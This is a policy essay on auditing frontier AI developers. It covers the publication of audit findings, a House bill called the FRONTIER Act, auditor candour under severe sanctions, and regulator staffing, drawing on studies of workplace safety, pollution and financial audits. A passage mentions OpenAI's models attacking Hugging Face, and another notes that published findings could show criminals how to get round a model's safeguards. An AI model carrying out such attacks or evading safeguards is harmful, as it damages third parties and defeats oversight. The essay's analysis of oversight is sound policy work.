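A regulator has to build a case before it can fine a developer, stop its model or ban an executive. With publication, the law requires the developer to release the auditor's findings, and customers, investors and others decide how to respond. The hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue earned $100 million by launching early and had only a 20% chance of being fined for it. If publication is automatic, the regulator doesn't have to bring or win a case, so the chance that the breach is published equals the auditor's 50% chance of finding it. At the same profit margin, publication would deter the early launch if a bad report cost the developer more than about 1.7% of a year's revenue.

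### Who can act on a published finding

Customers who rent a model by the month can switch within weeks, while those who have built it into their own software may need a year. Many customers also have little reason to switch. A law firm that drafts contracts with a model is unlikely to be harmed if a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, and some customers prefer fewer safeguards.

Investors in a listed company can sell their shares within minutes of reading a report, but those in a private company often have to wait for the next funding round. A bad report would probably hurt a company most just before it first sells shares to the public, which several AI developers may soon do. However, some investors might treat a finding that a model is dangerously capable as good news about the technology.

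Insurers can usually raise prices or refuse cover only when a policy is up for renewal. They depend less on publication than investors do, because they can demand the full report as a condition of cover.

Lawsuits usually come after harm has occurred, and a published warning then makes it hard for the developer to claim it didn't know about the problem. Shareholders could sue earlier if the report contradicts something the company told them.

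Rivals can act almost as quickly as shareholders, since their sales staff can quote the report the next morning. Rivals may also copy any technical details in it, or test less themselves if they learn that the market leader does very little testing.

### Five forms of publication

How much these readers can do depends on what they get to see. Suppose the auditor has found that the developer's 100-question cyber quiz is worthless:

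| What the developer publishes | What readers learn about the quiz | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Full report** | Why the quiz fails, and which attacks the auditor tried | Criminals and rivals can read it too |
| **Redacted report** | That the quiz is inadequate, and some of the reasons | The developer may cut the evidence that matters most |
| **Summary** | Perhaps only that cyber testing "needs improvement" | Its author can choose mild words |
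| **Grade** | A "C" for cyber testing | Grades mean little unless every auditor uses the same standard |
| **Fact of the audit** | Nothing | A developer with a terrible report looks the same as one with a good report |

A grade is the easiest kind of published finding to act on, but frontier AI isn't ready for grades because auditors have no agreed standard. For now, a redacted report with a short summary is the most sensible minimum, provided that someone other than the developer can check both.

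### What the FRONTIER Act would make public

Under the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives bill, a developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of an audit report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. The rule covers the annual compliance audit and the six-monthly adequacy assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO).

In both reports, the developer may redact trade secrets, details of its cybersecurity or its methods of preventing risk, and anything that would endanger public safety or national security. It may also remove personal information from an adequacy assessment and redact material from a compliance audit to comply with another law. It must describe and justify its redactions.

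The bill is stricter about adequacy assessments, where the developer may redact only what is "reasonably necessary". The under secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can request a review of any redaction they think goes too far. The under secretary then has 30 days to rule and may read the unredacted report. The IVO can't request a review, although it knows what was redacted. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to restore text it wrongly redacted, but an unjustified redaction would breach the publication rule, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

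If the hypothetical developer receives its assessment on 1 March, the public might not read about the quiz until 31 March, 11 days after the planned launch. A state attorney general who objected to a redaction that day might wait until 30 April for a ruling.

The bill also keeps some important documents from the public. After an assessment, the IVO gives an opinion on whether the developer's planned corrections are good enough, but the developer sends that opinion only to the government. The same is true of the supplemental report that an IVO must write within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. Customers could therefore keep relying on a favourable finding for months after the IVO had decided it was no longer valid. Congress should require the developer to publish at least a notice that the finding has lapsed.

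The public summary is another weak point. The developer writes it, and most readers will read nothing else. The bill bans false statements in the report that a developer publishes with each new model, and a separate penalty covers misrepresentations to the government after an assessment. Neither provision mentions the public summary. A prosecutor could argue that a misleading summary does not count as a summary, but it would be simpler to require the auditor to write it.

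Assessment reports and supporting materials that reach the under secretary would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The exemption makes it safer for developers to hand over secrets, but it also prevents journalists from using a records request to check a redaction. Officials could see the full assessment on request. The bill contradicts itself on compliance audits, because one clause gives officials a redacted report and another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of any publication it has redacted. The second clause is the better one to keep.

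### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Developers and evaluators are already arguing about publication, though no federal law requires it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have the developer's staff watch the evaluators at work.

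The companies' position may have softened during the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays that both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but usually removed secret details and let evaluators disclose large cuts.

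There are legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators this material and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could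 and could not discuss.

Readers therefore learned what METR had concluded but could check little of the reasoning. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. When a UK parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted report, Anthropic refused. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote on the company's behalf that the missing information could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied in a letter of the same title that reasons for withholding material from the public did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne gave Anthropic until 11 December to send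 a copy.

The public might not have seen much more under the FRONTIER Act, because the Act allows trade secrets to be redacted. But if METR's work had been an adequacy assessment, US officials could have read the whole report and challenged the redactions.

A report can also leave out evidence without redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on but still relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. A rule about redactions would not have covered that evidence, so an audit law should also require a list of the evidence behind each conclusion.

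The wording can also change between the private and public versions. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the private one.

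Even so, publication let an outside evaluator disagree openly with the company whose report it reviewed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator could use that disagreement as a reason to ask questions.

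OpenAI set tight terms for outside investigators after its models attacked Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

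In the longer term, secrecy also holds back safety standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop them by relying on opaque judgement, because the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is still so young. If auditors published an adequacy finding that explained why they thought a limit of 90 correct answers was wrong, other experts could test the argument, and a later regulator might have a standard to use.

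### Workplaces, restaurants and hiring software

The best evidence that publicity changes companies' behaviour comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Matthew Johnson, in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), compared what happened around workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff. The fines were nearly the same size, so the main difference was the publicity. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

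This is strong evidence that publicity deters other companies. Deterring others may matter less in frontier AI, because an audit law would examine every large developer each year, while OSHA rarely inspects most workplaces. But Johnson's results also suggest that employers worried about how their own workers would react. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care deeply about safety and could leave for a rival. Those researchers may respond to a bad report more strongly than customers do.

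In a more famous example, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants in 1998 to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, compared inspection scores, sales and hospital admissions before and after the change, with other parts of California as a control for admissions. Inspection scores improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Sales rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

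Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the health result in 2019 with more data and found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness. A large salmonella outbreak had raised illness in Southern California before the grades began, which made the later fall look like an effect of the policy. Diners may still have preferred cleaner restaurants, as the sales figures suggest, but that is weaker support for publication than the original study seemed to offer.

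The sales effect may not carry over to frontier AI either. The gap between A and C restaurants was nearly 7 percentage points, about four times the 1.7% loss that would deter the hypothetical developer. But a diner who sees a C can eat elsewhere, whereas a company that needs a frontier model has only a few sellers to choose from. If they all have the same weakness, switching won't avoid it, and if the worst-rated developer has the most capable model, many customers will stay. Diners also avoid a dirty kitchen to protect their own health, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may not be the developer's customers, so customers may have less reason to switch.

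New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows that a duty to publish audit findings can fail to produce many public reports. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

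Employers could decide for themselves whether their software influenced hiring enough to fall under the law, so an outsider couldn't tell whether an employer that had posted no report was violating the law or exempt from it. A later official review also criticised the city's enforcement. The FRONTIER Act would avoid some of this uncertainty, because the under secretary would publish a list of the large developers that had registered. A reader could then see which of them had posted no audit, although a developer that wrongly failed to register would not appear on the list.

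### Security, free speech and cautious wording

The most obvious objection to publication is that it can expose weaknesses. If the auditor explains how to get round a model's safeguards, criminals can use the method until the developer fixes the safeguards. Security researchers often deal with this by telling the company first and publishing the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. An audit law could delay the details in the same way. The public report would disclose at once that a serious weakness exists, and the regulator would receive the method in a confidential annex. The FRONTIER Act expressly allows such an annex for adequacy assessments. The annex protects the public only if the regulator has people who can understand it, and the developer shouldn't be able to move a whole finding into it.

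Publishing a finding also punishes the developer when the auditor is wrong. In the invented example of 100 models, 12 of the auditors' 15 alarms were false. A developer can't easily win back customers after a correction, so the law should let it publish its reply beside the finding. The FRONTIER Act's 30 days are enough time to write a reply.

A developer could also challenge the duty to publish under the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to compel speech. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that a state may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in its advertising. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that two California disclosure laws probably violated the First Amendment. One required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech, and the other required online services to assess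 the risk that children would see harmful material.

On this reasoning, compliance findings are safer than adequacy findings because they are factual, for example that a developer stopped its attack tests after 25 days when it had promised a month. An adequacy finding is an opinion on whether the developer's framework is good enough, and the developer will say that the state is forcing it to publish criticism it disputes.

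Congress could avoid much of this dispute by making the auditor send the report to the regulator and having the regulator publish it, because the government would then be speaking for itself. The developer might still object to handing over information, as companies did in the California case about children. But the law in that case required companies to give their own opinions, while an audit law would require the developer to provide records and an outside auditor to give an opinion. The regulator would have to follow federal limits on revealing trade secrets.

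Reports may become blander once auditors know that journalists and victims' lawyers will read them. After Los Angeles restaurants had to display their inspection grades, unusually many scored just enough for an A, which suggests that inspectors were reluctant to deduct the point that would have lowered the grade to a B. An AI auditor could similarly understate a serious concern by listing it under "areas for further development", without writing anything false.

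A fixed format would make it harder for an auditor to play down findings in the public report. The rules could require that report to state how serious each finding is on a common scale, what correction the auditor recommended and the date by which the developer should make it. The lead auditor could then certify that the public and confidential versions agree on these points. This would stop an auditor from giving the public a milder rating than the regulator, but not from understating a finding in both versions.

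## Keeping auditors candid when sanctions are severe

An auditor may soften its findings to keep a client. The developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one next year, so a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win business. But an auditor with no financial ties may also soften a finding because it hesitates to trigger a drastic sanction on uncertain evidence. Someone who is 60% sure that a model is dangerous may be willing to demand a better test but very reluctant to report a finding that would take the model away from millions of users.

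An auditor's dependence on the developer and its hesitation to trigger severe sanctions need different remedies. If the regulator chose and paid the auditor for the developer with the 100-question quiz, the auditor would lose nothing by offending the developer. But it might still hesitate to report a serious finding if doing so automatically stopped the launch.

### When a bigger sanction deters less

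A lawmaker who raises a sanction may not raise the expected penalty, because a larger sanction can be less likely to be imposed. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, shows that if courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may then encourage crime, so Andreoni concludes that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

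The same reasoning applies to an auditor who has to decide whether to call a fault serious. Suppose that:

- q is the probability, in the auditor's judgement, that the fault is real and serious.
- S is the sanction that follows a serious finding.
- a × S is what a false alarm costs the auditor, for instance in lost reputation and disputes with the developer. It is a fraction, a, of the sanction.
- m is what it costs the auditor to stay silent about a fault that turns out to be real.

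The auditor does better by reporting whenever q × m > (1 − q) × a × S, which is the same as

q > aS ÷ (aS + m)

The right-hand side is the auditor's threshold, and it rises with S. Suppose a false alarm costs the auditor a tenth of the sanction and a missed fault costs it $15 million. Suppose also that of every ten developers with a serious fault, the evidence leaves the auditor less than 40% sure of the fault in four cases, between 40% and 73% sure in five, and more than 73% sure in one.

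| Sanction | Cost of a false alarm to the auditor | How sure the auditor must be | Serious faults reported | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$100 million** | $10 million | 40% | 6 in 10 | 0.6 × 100 = $60 million |
| **$400 million** | $40 million | 73% | 1 in 10 | 0.1 × 400 = $40 million |

Quadrupling the sanction lowers the expected penalty by a third only because so many of the invented cases fall between the two thresholds. If the auditor's certainty were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the auditor would report 27% of serious faults under the larger sanction, and the expected penalty would rise to $109 million. A fourfold sanction deters less only if it cuts reporting by more than three quarters. Nobody has measured how sure frontier auditors usually are, but they seldom get conclusive evidence at today's assurance levels, so it is plausible that they are only about half certain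 in many cases.

In the model, a large sanction could stay effective if auditors had better access, which would make them surer of the faults that are real. Lawmakers could also raise the cost to auditors of staying silent. If missing a real fault cost the auditor $60 million, the threshold for the $400 million sanction would fall back to 40% and the expected penalty would be $240 million. Auditors would then raise more false alarms, each very costly to a developer that had done nothing wrong.

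The most direct evidence of hesitation comes from juries. In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1772 and 1871. They could compare offences because Parliament abolished the death penalty for different offences at different times. According to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), abolition raised the chance of a conviction by 22 percentage points. The chance also rose by about 5 points when the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts across the Atlantic, and both effects lasted.

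The jurors in this study had no client to please, so dependence on a client can't explain their hesitation. But auditors may hesitate much less than jurors did, because a finding that might delay a product launch is very different from a verdict that could send a thief to the gallows.

In the simple model in *How to Be Reasonable* (2016), a post on the economics blog The Big Questions, jurors weigh an average person's risk of being wrongly convicted against that person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and should accept weaker evidence when the punishment is harsher. Jurors at the Old Bailey did the reverse. Auditors have even less reason than jurors to follow the post's advice, because the public gets most of the benefit of a correct alarm, while the auditor has to answer for a false one.

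### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on dependence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with that regulator on 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them:

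- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

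The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the usual cost of taking and analysing the samples, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The engineers who re-measured the same plants found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

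Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them than at those that had, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

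The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains why only the dirtiest ones cleaned up. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

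Both groups of plants faced the same penalties, so the experiment tests the effects of auditor dependence and checking, not the effect of severity. It still offers some reassurance that auditors can be honest when penalties are severe. The regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, and the auditors became much more honest even though their reports could lead to the same penalty again.

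We shouldn't expect an equally large effect in frontier AI, because a second engineer can repeat a pollution reading with the same instrument, but a second expert may honestly disagree about whether a cyber test is adequate. The researchers also introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't show which part mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped.

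### Bankruptcy warnings and emissions tests

Financial auditors face a decision much like an AI auditor's. If they seriously doubt that a company will survive the near future, they must issue a going-concern warning, which can frighten lenders and help cause the company to fail.

Companies try to avoid these warnings by looking for a more agreeable auditor. The American Accounting Association describes a study that estimated that 57% of the companies in its sample had shopped for an opinion. Auditors gave warnings to 16% of the shoppers and 28% of the others. Companies that shop may differ in other ways, but such differences are less likely to explain the gap among the 142 companies that later filed for bankruptcy. In that group, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19% of the rest.

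Auditors may be less likely to give warnings when staying silent carries less legal risk. In 1995 the US Congress made it harder for shareholders to bring class actions, which gave auditors "litigation relief", according to the Journal of Accountancy. In *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (2002), Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan examined 383 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. After the change, auditors were less likely to have given a warning before the bankruptcy, even allowing for each company's size and financial condition. Geiger and Raghunandan note that the Securities and Exchange Commission also said in 2000 that less threat of litigation can influence how auditors behave. Because the study compares years before and after the law, it can't rule out other causes, such as the long economic boom of the 1990s.

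Heavy liability can also make auditors warn too often. In 2013 Steven Kaplan and David Williams found that going-concern warnings reduce an auditor's risk of being sued, so an auditor who fears lawsuits has a reason to issue them even for healthy companies.

Competition between auditors can make dependence worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. A garage that fails a customer's car risks losing repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. Garages with more rivals nearby were more likely to pass cars and more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient when they faced competition.

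This complicates the FRONTIER Act's aim of a larger audit market. The Act calls for yearly advice on developing a "competitive and robust" market of independent verification organizations (IVOs). More IVOs would shorten queues, but as long as developers choose their own, each new IVO also gives them another chance to find a lenient one.

A stricter standard doesn't solve the problem either. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* reports that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. If a regulator lowered the limit on the quiz from 90 correct answers to 60, the developer's score of 62 might become 59 at the next audit.

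| Evidence | What changed or differed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Who chose, paid and checked the auditor | Dependence and checking |
| American Accounting Association | Whether the client shopped for an opinion | Dependence |
| Bennett and colleagues | The number of rival testers nearby | Dependence |
| Pierce and Snyder | The strictness of the standard | Neither dependence nor severity directly |
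| Geiger and Raghunandan's study of 383 bankruptcies | The auditor's own exposure to lawsuits | Severity for a silent auditor |
| Bindler and Hjalmarsson | The punishment for the accused | Severity for the accused, with jurors in place of auditors |

None of these studies measures whether auditors soften their findings when the client faces a harsher sanction. The argument for limiting sanctions therefore relies on theory and on evidence about juries, although there is a strong case for ending auditors' dependence on developers.

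### Punishing the auditor

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Carl Bass, a partner in Andersen's standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and in 2001 Andersen removed Bass from its Enron work.

After Enron collapsed, prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002. The sentence was a fine of only $500,000, but a convicted firm could not audit public companies, so Andersen, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, gave up that work in August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had no business left.

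Other auditors seem to have become more cautious. Geiger, Raghunandan and Dasaratha Rama found that auditors were more likely to give bankruptcy warnings after December 2001, though Congress and the press also began watching the profession closely at that time. But Andersen's collapse made the same sanction harder to use again. In 2005 another large accounting firm, KPMG, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial. Many observers believed the prosecutors feared reducing the four remaining large firms to three. Andreoni's argument applies to auditors too, since prosecutors hesitate to seek a penalty that would destroy the firm.

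An auditor can fail without softening its findings, as happened with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997 and could have suspended the certificate that PIP needed to sell in the EU. But TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone and the paperwork before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

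The threat of liability did little to make TÜV more suspicious, perhaps because nobody knew whether it was liable. A French court held it responsible in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and another appeal court found it negligent in 2021. Between the two appeal rulings, the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, but did have to act on any evidence of a fault. EU law now requires a surprise visit to medical device makers at least once every five years. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be letting auditors choose without notice which model, server or test log to see.

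### How the FRONTIER Act would influence auditors

The July 2026 text of the House of Representatives bill gives auditors some reasons to be candid and some reasons to be careful.

Its rule on fees helps only a little. A developer may not tie payment for its annual compliance audit to the result, and the developer and auditor may not hold financial interests in each other. The section on IVOs has no such rule, although the under secretary who licenses them must write conflict-of-interest requirements and could include one. Even with a flat fee, the developer picks the auditor and can pick another next time. A flat fee was only one of several changes in Gujarat, and Duflo and colleagues argue that fixed pay without random assignment would still have left plants free to shop for a favourable auditor.

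An IVO must send its final report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't bargain over it before officials see it. This reduces the effect of the IVO's dependence on the developer, though the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft. The IVO may also become more hesitant to report concerns it is unsure about, because it can no longer raise them in writing with the developer alone and allow a few weeks for investigation. For compliance audits, the developer still gets the report first.

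The licensing rules give IVOs a much stronger incentive to be candid. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence only by proving that it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. In the model, this increases the penalty for silence. An IVO would be safe if it had called the quiz worthless and recommended a realistic test, but not if it had called the quiz "an area for improvement".

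A nervous IVO could abuse this defence by listing 200 possible weaknesses and recommending a correction for each, so that whatever went wrong would be on the list. A report like that is nearly as unhelpful as a lenient one. The under secretary could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings and giving no credit for a warning near the bottom of a long list.

Mandatory revocation may also be too severe for the regulator to use. Perhaps five companies would be large enough to need an IVO, so the market might support only three or four IVOs. Revoking one licence could leave a developer with no assessor for months. Officials would then have the same reason to hold back as the prosecutors in the KPMG case, and they could do so by not making the finding that requires revocation. Fines, a ban on taking new clients and the suspension of individual assessors would be easier to impose.

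The immunity rule has the opposite effect. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If a cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property and hurt nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO even if it had lied. The bill forbids IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations, but its civil penalties for breaking the IVO rules apply to developers, so an IVO that lied would mainly risk losing its licence.

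There is a good argument for some immunity, because a catastrophe could cost thousands of times an IVO's annual fees, and without protection few firms would take the job and few insurers would cover them. But the bill protects the wrong kind of mistake. It covers losses that result from a catastrophe, so it shields an IVO that was too lenient, while nothing in the clause stops a developer from suing an IVO that wrongly delayed its launch. Congress could reverse this by protecting adverse findings made in good faith and leaving IVOs liable, up to a fixed cap, for favourable findings made recklessly. The cap would keep one bad report from destroying a firm the way Andersen was destroyed.

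Under the mandatory referral rule, the consequences of an audit depend heavily on a few words in the IVO's conclusion. If the IVO concludes that the quiz is a material weakness, the developer has to write a letter. If it concludes that the same weakness poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can stop the model. The IVO may report other violations to the authorities, but the law requires a referral to the secretary only for this conclusion.

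An auditor who doesn't want to be responsible for a shutdown will avoid calling a danger imminent, and the bill's vague definition of imminence makes that easy. The duty also begins only when the IVO "determines" that the danger is imminent, so an IVO that never reaches a conclusion hasn't broken the rule. Findings under the FRONTIER Act could bunch just below "imminent", as readings in Gujarat did just below the legal limit. IVOs could report many serious and urgent weaknesses but make almost no referrals.

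The bill contains part of a solution. When an IVO withdraws an earlier favourable finding, its supplemental report must assess whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill also required this assessment in regular reports, an IVO could no longer avoid the issue by leaving it out, and would have to state explicitly in a signed report if it judged that there was no such risk.

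### Making candour less costly

Graded findings are the simplest way to reduce hesitation. In the invented example, the law could attach the $100 million sanction to findings that the auditor considers at least 40% likely to be right, and the $400 million sanction only to those above 73%. Five faults in ten would lead to the smaller sanction and one to the larger, so the expected penalty would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 400, or $90 million, which is more than either sanction achieves alone. A timid auditor might still put the clearest case in the lower grade, but the expected penalty would then be $60 million, the same as with the smaller sanction alone.

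For this to work, reports must rate seriousness and certainty separately. "We think there is a 30% chance that this model could help someone build a biological weapon" is a serious finding based on thin evidence. If the form has only one scale for both, the auditor will probably rate the finding "moderate", and the regulator will see it grouped with minor problems such as missing paperwork.

Lawmakers can also separate fact-finding from sanctioning. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration does that. An AI auditor could describe what it tested, what it found, how much harm might follow and how soon, and leave the secretary to decide whether the danger is "imminent". This separation helps only if the regulator has a real choice. Old Bailey jurors left sentencing to the judge,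 but they knew what penalty the law prescribed and acquitted more people when that penalty was death. An auditor who expects every grave finding to end in a shutdown will hesitate in the same way, even if someone else orders it.

Neither reform would do much to reduce auditors' dependence on developers. The best starting point for that is the Gujarat rules, under which a regulator assigns the auditor and a central fund pays a fixed fee. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay registration fees, so Congress could collect audit fees the same way. Developers will object that a regulator might send them an unsuitable firm. They could be allowed to reject an auditor for a proven conflict of interest or a lack of security clearance, but not to choose the replacement.

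Re-audits would give assigned auditors a reason to do the work properly. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but never requires one, and the same IVO could carry it out. If five developers each receive two reports a year, checking a random 20% would mean only two re-audits, which another IVO could do. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model that was audited, because testing a later version proves little about the first report. The first auditor should be penalized for leaving out evidence or claiming tests it never ran, but not for reaching a different opinion, since experts can honestly disagree about adequacy.

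Rotation alone does not keep auditors candid. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet auditors still gave false passes for 29% of readings. When the client chooses the successor, rotation gives it a regular chance to pick a more lenient auditor. Frequent changes are also expensive where each new auditor needs months to understand the client's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings. A single term of about three years, which the developer can't shorten or renew, would give the auditor time to learn the systems and no reason to go easy on the developer to keep the contract.

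Whistleblower protection matters because only people inside the developer or the audit firm may know that someone has softened a report. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. An engineer could use it, but the bill wouldn't stop the developer from firing them afterwards. A softened finding also isn't a safety incident, so the bill would give a junior assessor who saw a partner change "serious" to "moderate" no way to report it.

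Sarbanes-Oxley offers a model for protecting the auditor's own staff. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the Act's ban on retaliation protects employees of a public company's contractors as well as the company's own. A frontier AI law should extend the same protection to employees of private developers and their contractors, including staff of the subcontractors that IVOs may hire for specialised tests. It should also void any confidentiality agreement that would stop an assessor from showing the regulator an earlier draft. Auditors should have to keep those drafts, noting who changed each rating and why, so that a whistleblower like Bass would have a record to point to.

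## Giving the regulator enough staff, money and speed

A candid audit report has no effect if nobody at the regulator has time to act on it. When the report on the developer with the 100-question quiz arrives, officials have to read it and pick out the claims that matter. They then check those claims, for example by running a realistic break-in test on the same version of the model, and decide what to order. If the developer sues, they have to defend the order in court, with witnesses who can explain the tests to a judge. Finally, someone has to confirm that the developer actually made the correction.

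### How many people the work takes

Nobody has yet run such a system for frontier AI, so any estimate depends on guesses about how long each job takes. Suppose that a regulator supervises six developers, each with two audit reports a year, and that an official works 200 days a year after leave and training.

| Job | Assumption | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Read** | 3 people for 10 days on each of 12 reports | 360 |
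| **Check** | 4 people for 15 days on each of 12 reports | 720 |
| **Decide** | 3 people for 5 days on each of 12 reports | 180 |
| **Defend in court** | Developers contest 2 orders a year, and each case takes 400 days of work | 800 |
| **Confirm correction** | 9 of the 12 reports lead to corrections, which take 20 days each to confirm | 180 |
| **Total** | | 2,240 |

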